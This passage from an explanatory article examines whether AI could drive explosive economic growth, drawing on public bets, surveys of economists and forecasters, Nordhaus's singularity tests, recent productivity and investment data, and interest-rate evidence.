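MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win their bet with Moll and Ho if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. The bet uses the peak instead of the previous year's figure so that a rebound after a recession doesn't count as fast growth. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices. If no quarter qualifies, Moll and Ho win in early 2034.

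At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and their opponents think it is higher. The stakes are imperfect evidence of these beliefs, because MacAskill's side would win when most people were much richer and the money mattered less. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

The bet tests the extreme forecasts but is a poor test of the more moderate ones. In the extreme scenario, growth would be fast enough for MacAskill's side to win by early 2030. If growth averaged 8 percent through 2033, Moll would win, even though that is far above the 4 to 5 percent baseline.

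Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet, also at odds of four to one, that deals with the measurement problem differently. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043. Energy use could reveal rapid growth that GDP statistics missed, though an economy could also grow quickly by using energy more efficiently.

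### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from a wider group between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that American GDP would grow 2.5 percent a year. Government and private forecasts are typically 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

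The respondents also considered three levels of AI progress by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

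The scenarios counted an ability only if AI could match people's cost and reliability, but did not assume that firms would use it. On average, economists gave moderate progress a 47 percent chance and rapid progress 14 percent.

If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050. American GDP that year would be $54.7 trillion, a quarter larger than the $43.7 trillion that growth of 2.5 percent would produce. The United States last averaged more than 3.5 percent over a decade in 1992–2001, so even with extremely capable AI, the median forecast is within the range of recent history. The economists' 80 percent range for growth under rapid progress is 1 to 7 percent, which is wide but stays below double digits.

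These forecasts conflict with the growth models. Erdil and Besiroglu find that many models predict explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all work, even when investment takes time. The economists in the survey attributed their lower forecasts to slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, and conflict between countries. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 often expected AI to cause major scientific breakthroughs.

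To find out why forecasts differ, Karger and colleagues compared each person's probabilities for the three levels of AI progress with their growth forecasts for each level. For example, an economist who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and expects growth of 3 percent if it happens and 2 percent otherwise, would have an average forecast of 2.1 percent. A colleague who agrees about the effects of rapid progress but gives it a 50 percent chance would forecast 2.5 percent. Another who agrees about the 14 percent chance but expects rapid progress to produce 10 percent growth would forecast 3.1 percent.

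Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Moll and Imas, for example, expect AI's abilities to keep exploding but economic growth to stay in single digits. Persuading them that AI will improve even faster might not change their forecast much.

A survey by Korinek and colleagues shows how much the choice of economic model matters. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They then entered each person's answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, more than twice the 2.5 percent that members of the public had forecast directly in the earlier survey. Part of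 the difference may be due to changes in people's views of AI, since the second survey took place more than five months later. But people can also hold beliefs that produce 5 percent growth in the model without expecting growth close to that rate.

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities grow, how quickly AI spreads, and how much it raises productivity. If experts disagree for the reasons the survey found, evidence on adoption and productivity would help resolve their disagreement more than better scores on AI benchmarks would. Clear answers may take longer than Korinek suggests, because the three scenarios hardly diverge before 2028 and an unrelated economic shock could hide the early differences.

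## What the data show so far

If AI is going to accelerate growth, some statistics should change before total output does. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) worked out which ones and checked whether they had begun to change.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The tests come from a model in which computers and software keep getting cheaper and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above 1. Firms buy more and more machines for each worker, so capital grows faster than output, and information technology makes up a rising share of capital. Because σ is above 1, capital's share of income also rises, which speeds up growth. If capital grows 10 percent a year and labour 1 percent, the growth accounting formula implies that together they add 4.6 percentage points to output growth when capital's share is 40 percent, and 8.2 points when it is 80 percent.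 Wages also rise faster because each worker has more machines to work with.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019 |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It rose about half a point a year | Labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since at least 1947 |
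| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices fell slowly, except for computers | Memory chips and software cost more |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Capital grew 2.7% and output 2.6% in 2025 |
| Information technology comes to dominate capital | Its share rose slowly | Investment in computers is growing at a 37% annual rate |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Real hourly pay rose 0.7% in the past year |

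When Nordhaus wrote, only the shares of capital and of information technology were moving in the direction consistent with a coming singularity. Both were moving so slowly that he did not expect one before 2100.

The recent productivity, pay and labour share figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity growth now passes Nordhaus's test compared with the 2010s, but it is barely above its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The labour share is more striking, but the share of output that doesn't go to workers is still only 47 percent, and at half a point a year it would take more than a century to reach 100 percent. That share also includes profits from market power, which can rise without any automation. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the past year.

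The wage test could fail even if a singularity were close, because wages need not rise when machines can fully replace workers. Extrapolating slow trends is also risky, because shares could move quickly once machines can replace labour. In the earlier example of explosive growth, labour's share falls from 60 to 13 percent in five years. Nordhaus's tests can therefore show that such a process has not begun, but they are poor at predicting when it might begin.

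### The recent pickup in productivity

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The estimate published a month earlier was 3.6 percent. Growth over the whole year was a more ordinary 2.4 percent, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

Quarterly growth figures are too erratic to show much about AI. GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

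Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) examined the longer pickup in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They conclude that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that most of the pickup predates generative AI. They found small and mixed effects on the labour market, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, but a single quarter is weak evidence against their conclusions.

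Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, according to the Chinese news article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). Had productivity kept growing at 1.5 percent a year instead of 2.3 percent, it would now be about 5 percent lower, so on Furman's estimate AI explains roughly a tenth of the pickup. He expects AI to help raise productivity growth to about 2.5 percent a year.

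Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment, or because firms work people and machines harder. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the second effect. That measure grew only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that none of the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 came from TFP. The official figure for TFP growth in 2025 is higher, at 0.8 percent, but still below the 1950–2023 average of 1.2 percent.

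### Growth from building AI

Building data centres raises GDP even if nobody uses them productively, because investment counts as output. The New York Fed estimates that the major AI firms invested roughly $300 billion in 2025. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that companies have announced data-centre plans worth about $1.5 trillion, or 5 percent of a year's GDP.

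In *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, O'Trakoun (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Investment figures overstate the gain to GDP unless we subtract imported equipment. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract the effect of trade in computers and parts. They count only part of this trade effect, based on how much of the country's trade is in capital goods rather than consumer goods, because trade figures for computers include household laptops as well as servers.

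Research finds that the AI buildout contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, even after subtracting imports. But this net contribution varied a great deal, and in quarters when imports jumped, they offset much of the investment's contribution to growth.

By a rough estimate, AI investment accounted for only a small part of US economic growth in the third quarter of 2026. The first official figures, reported in Rainey (2026), *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, showed GDP growing at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, computer investment at 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent. Computers are about 1.3 percent of GDP and software about 2 percent, so computers added roughly 0.5 points to growth and software 0.2. If imports offset nearly all of the computers' contribution, as they have recently, about 0.2 points remain, plus the contribution of buildings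 and power equipment.

This estimate could be too low or too high. The official revision later raised software investment, and subtracting imports also removes the value of chip design done in the United States, which GDP misses. However, much of the software has nothing to do with AI, and data centres compete with other construction for workers and materials. Rainey notes that housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate as data centres displaced home building.

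Investment spending adds directly to growth only while it is rising. If spending on American-made data centres rose from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it would add about a point to that year's growth. If it then stayed at 2 percent, it would add almost nothing the following year, except through what the data centres produced.

Prices also indicate that AI has so far affected demand more than supply. Carollo and colleagues find that the AI buildout has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together, these increases raised headline inflation. Widespread productivity gains would tend to lower costs instead.

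### Growth from using AI

About 18 percent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026), and the share has risen since. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that the executives they surveyed perceived larger gains from AI than their firms' figures showed. The executives may be too optimistic, or sales may take time to reflect the improvements. The gains seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from the cost savings that the task-share formula counts.

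Total productivity can change little even when productivity within firms changes a lot. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while most have not used it at scale and some have become less productive because they are paying people to experiment, as in the J-curve. If a tenth of the economy became 10 percent more productive and another fifth lost 3 percent to experimentation, total productivity would rise only 0.4 percent. If the experimenters later gained 10 percent as well, the total gain would reach 3 percent.

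The most striking figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. Across the whole economy, it rose 2.2 percent. If the sector makes up 5 percent of GDP, the 6 percentage points above its average added about 0.3 points to national growth.

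But this sector produces AI as well as using it. A new data centre needs few workers, so filling one with chips raises output per worker even if no employee works differently. Soto and colleagues looked at a wider group of industries that AI could affect strongly, including finance and professional services. Productivity grew faster there than in less exposed industries, but it had done so for years, and the gap had not clearly widened by July.

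Research using the national accounts is also inconclusive. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) find in their main model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the result is less robust in an alternative version of the model.

### The interest-rate test

Financial markets might reveal expectations of fast growth before any of it arrives. Someone who earns $100,000 and expects to earn $400,000 in 15 years has little reason to save, and might prefer to borrow. If most people feel this way, there are too few lenders, and interest rates have to rise until people are willing to wait. In the standard model:

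real interest rate = impatience + c × expected growth in consumption per person

The real rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and c measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If c is 1 and impatience is 1 percent, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the real rate from 3 to 11 percent. Expecting faster growth can also raise inflation. Angelo (2026) reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed argue households may treat news about AI as a sign that their pay will rise, which could push up prices before AI has raised output.

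Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this test to AI in 2023. They found that countries where forecasters expected faster growth tended to have higher long-term real interest rates. They concluded from the low rates at the time that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within about thirty years. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors expected slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

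There are several reasons not to rely on this test. Real rates also depend on government borrowing and how much firms want to invest, so the data-centre boom could raise them even if nobody expected to become much richer. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. Investors who expect explosive growth may be too few to move bond prices, and a bet against long-term bonds could lose money for years before it paid off.

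Bond yields also depend on when investors expect growth to accelerate. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent for twenty years and then average 10 percent for ten, the real yield on a 30-year bond would be about 2.7 percentage points higher, but the yield on a 10-year bond would not change. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon. They are weaker evidence about whether it will happen, since investors have no experience of an economy in which machines can replace most labour.

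### What flat figures can tell us

Annual TFP growth since the Second World War has typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points around its average. If we knew the old average exactly and each year were independent, the time needed to detect a lasting rise, at two standard errors, would be:

years needed = (2 × 1.5 / rise in growth)²

A rise of 3 percentage points would be visible after one year, a rise of 1 point after nine years, and a rise of half a point after 36. The figures so far therefore rule out explosive growth that has already begun, but not a modest gain. Korinek and colleagues' estimate for mid-2026 implies a total TFP gain of about 0.3 percent, which is far too small to see in national data.

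Steady growth figures are also weak evidence about future growth. If one model predicts slow growth in later years and another predicts fast growth, but both predict about 2 percent in 2026, observing 2 percent that year doesn't change their relative odds. It is evidence only against models that predict large effects from AI by now, such as GATE.

Soto and colleagues expect changes to appear first in AI's abilities and costs, then in investment and adoption, and finally in productivity and jobs. Abilities and costs are less informative about growth, because many economists who expect slow growth also expect AI to improve rapidly. Investment is ambiguous too, since firms can spend heavily on a technology that disappoints. It would be stronger evidence of faster growth if revenue from AI began to pay for the data centres, as the economic feedback loop requires. In July, 冯 reported that Alphabet,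 Google's parent company, had spent so much that its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had turned negative despite rapid revenue growth.

Among existing statistics, the productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI would probably be the first to distinguish between the models. Suppose AI adds 3 points to annual growth in industries that make up a third of the economy. National growth would rise by 1 point, which would take nine years to detect. The growth gap between the two groups of industries would rise by 3 points, which would be visible in about three years even if the gap normally varied by 2.5 points a year. Comparing the groups also removes some of the noise from recessions, which affect both. The information sector would have to be analyzed separately because its figures combine building AI with using it.

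A direct measure of automation could be even more useful. Jones and Tonetti used estimates that people do about 19 percent of tasks and that this share has shrunk by 1.7 percent a year. At that pace, it would be 18 percent after three years. If it shrank by 10 percent a year, fast enough for double-digit growth, it would be below 14 percent. Business surveys mostly record whether firms use AI. Asking the same firms every year which tasks still need a person would measure how the share changes.
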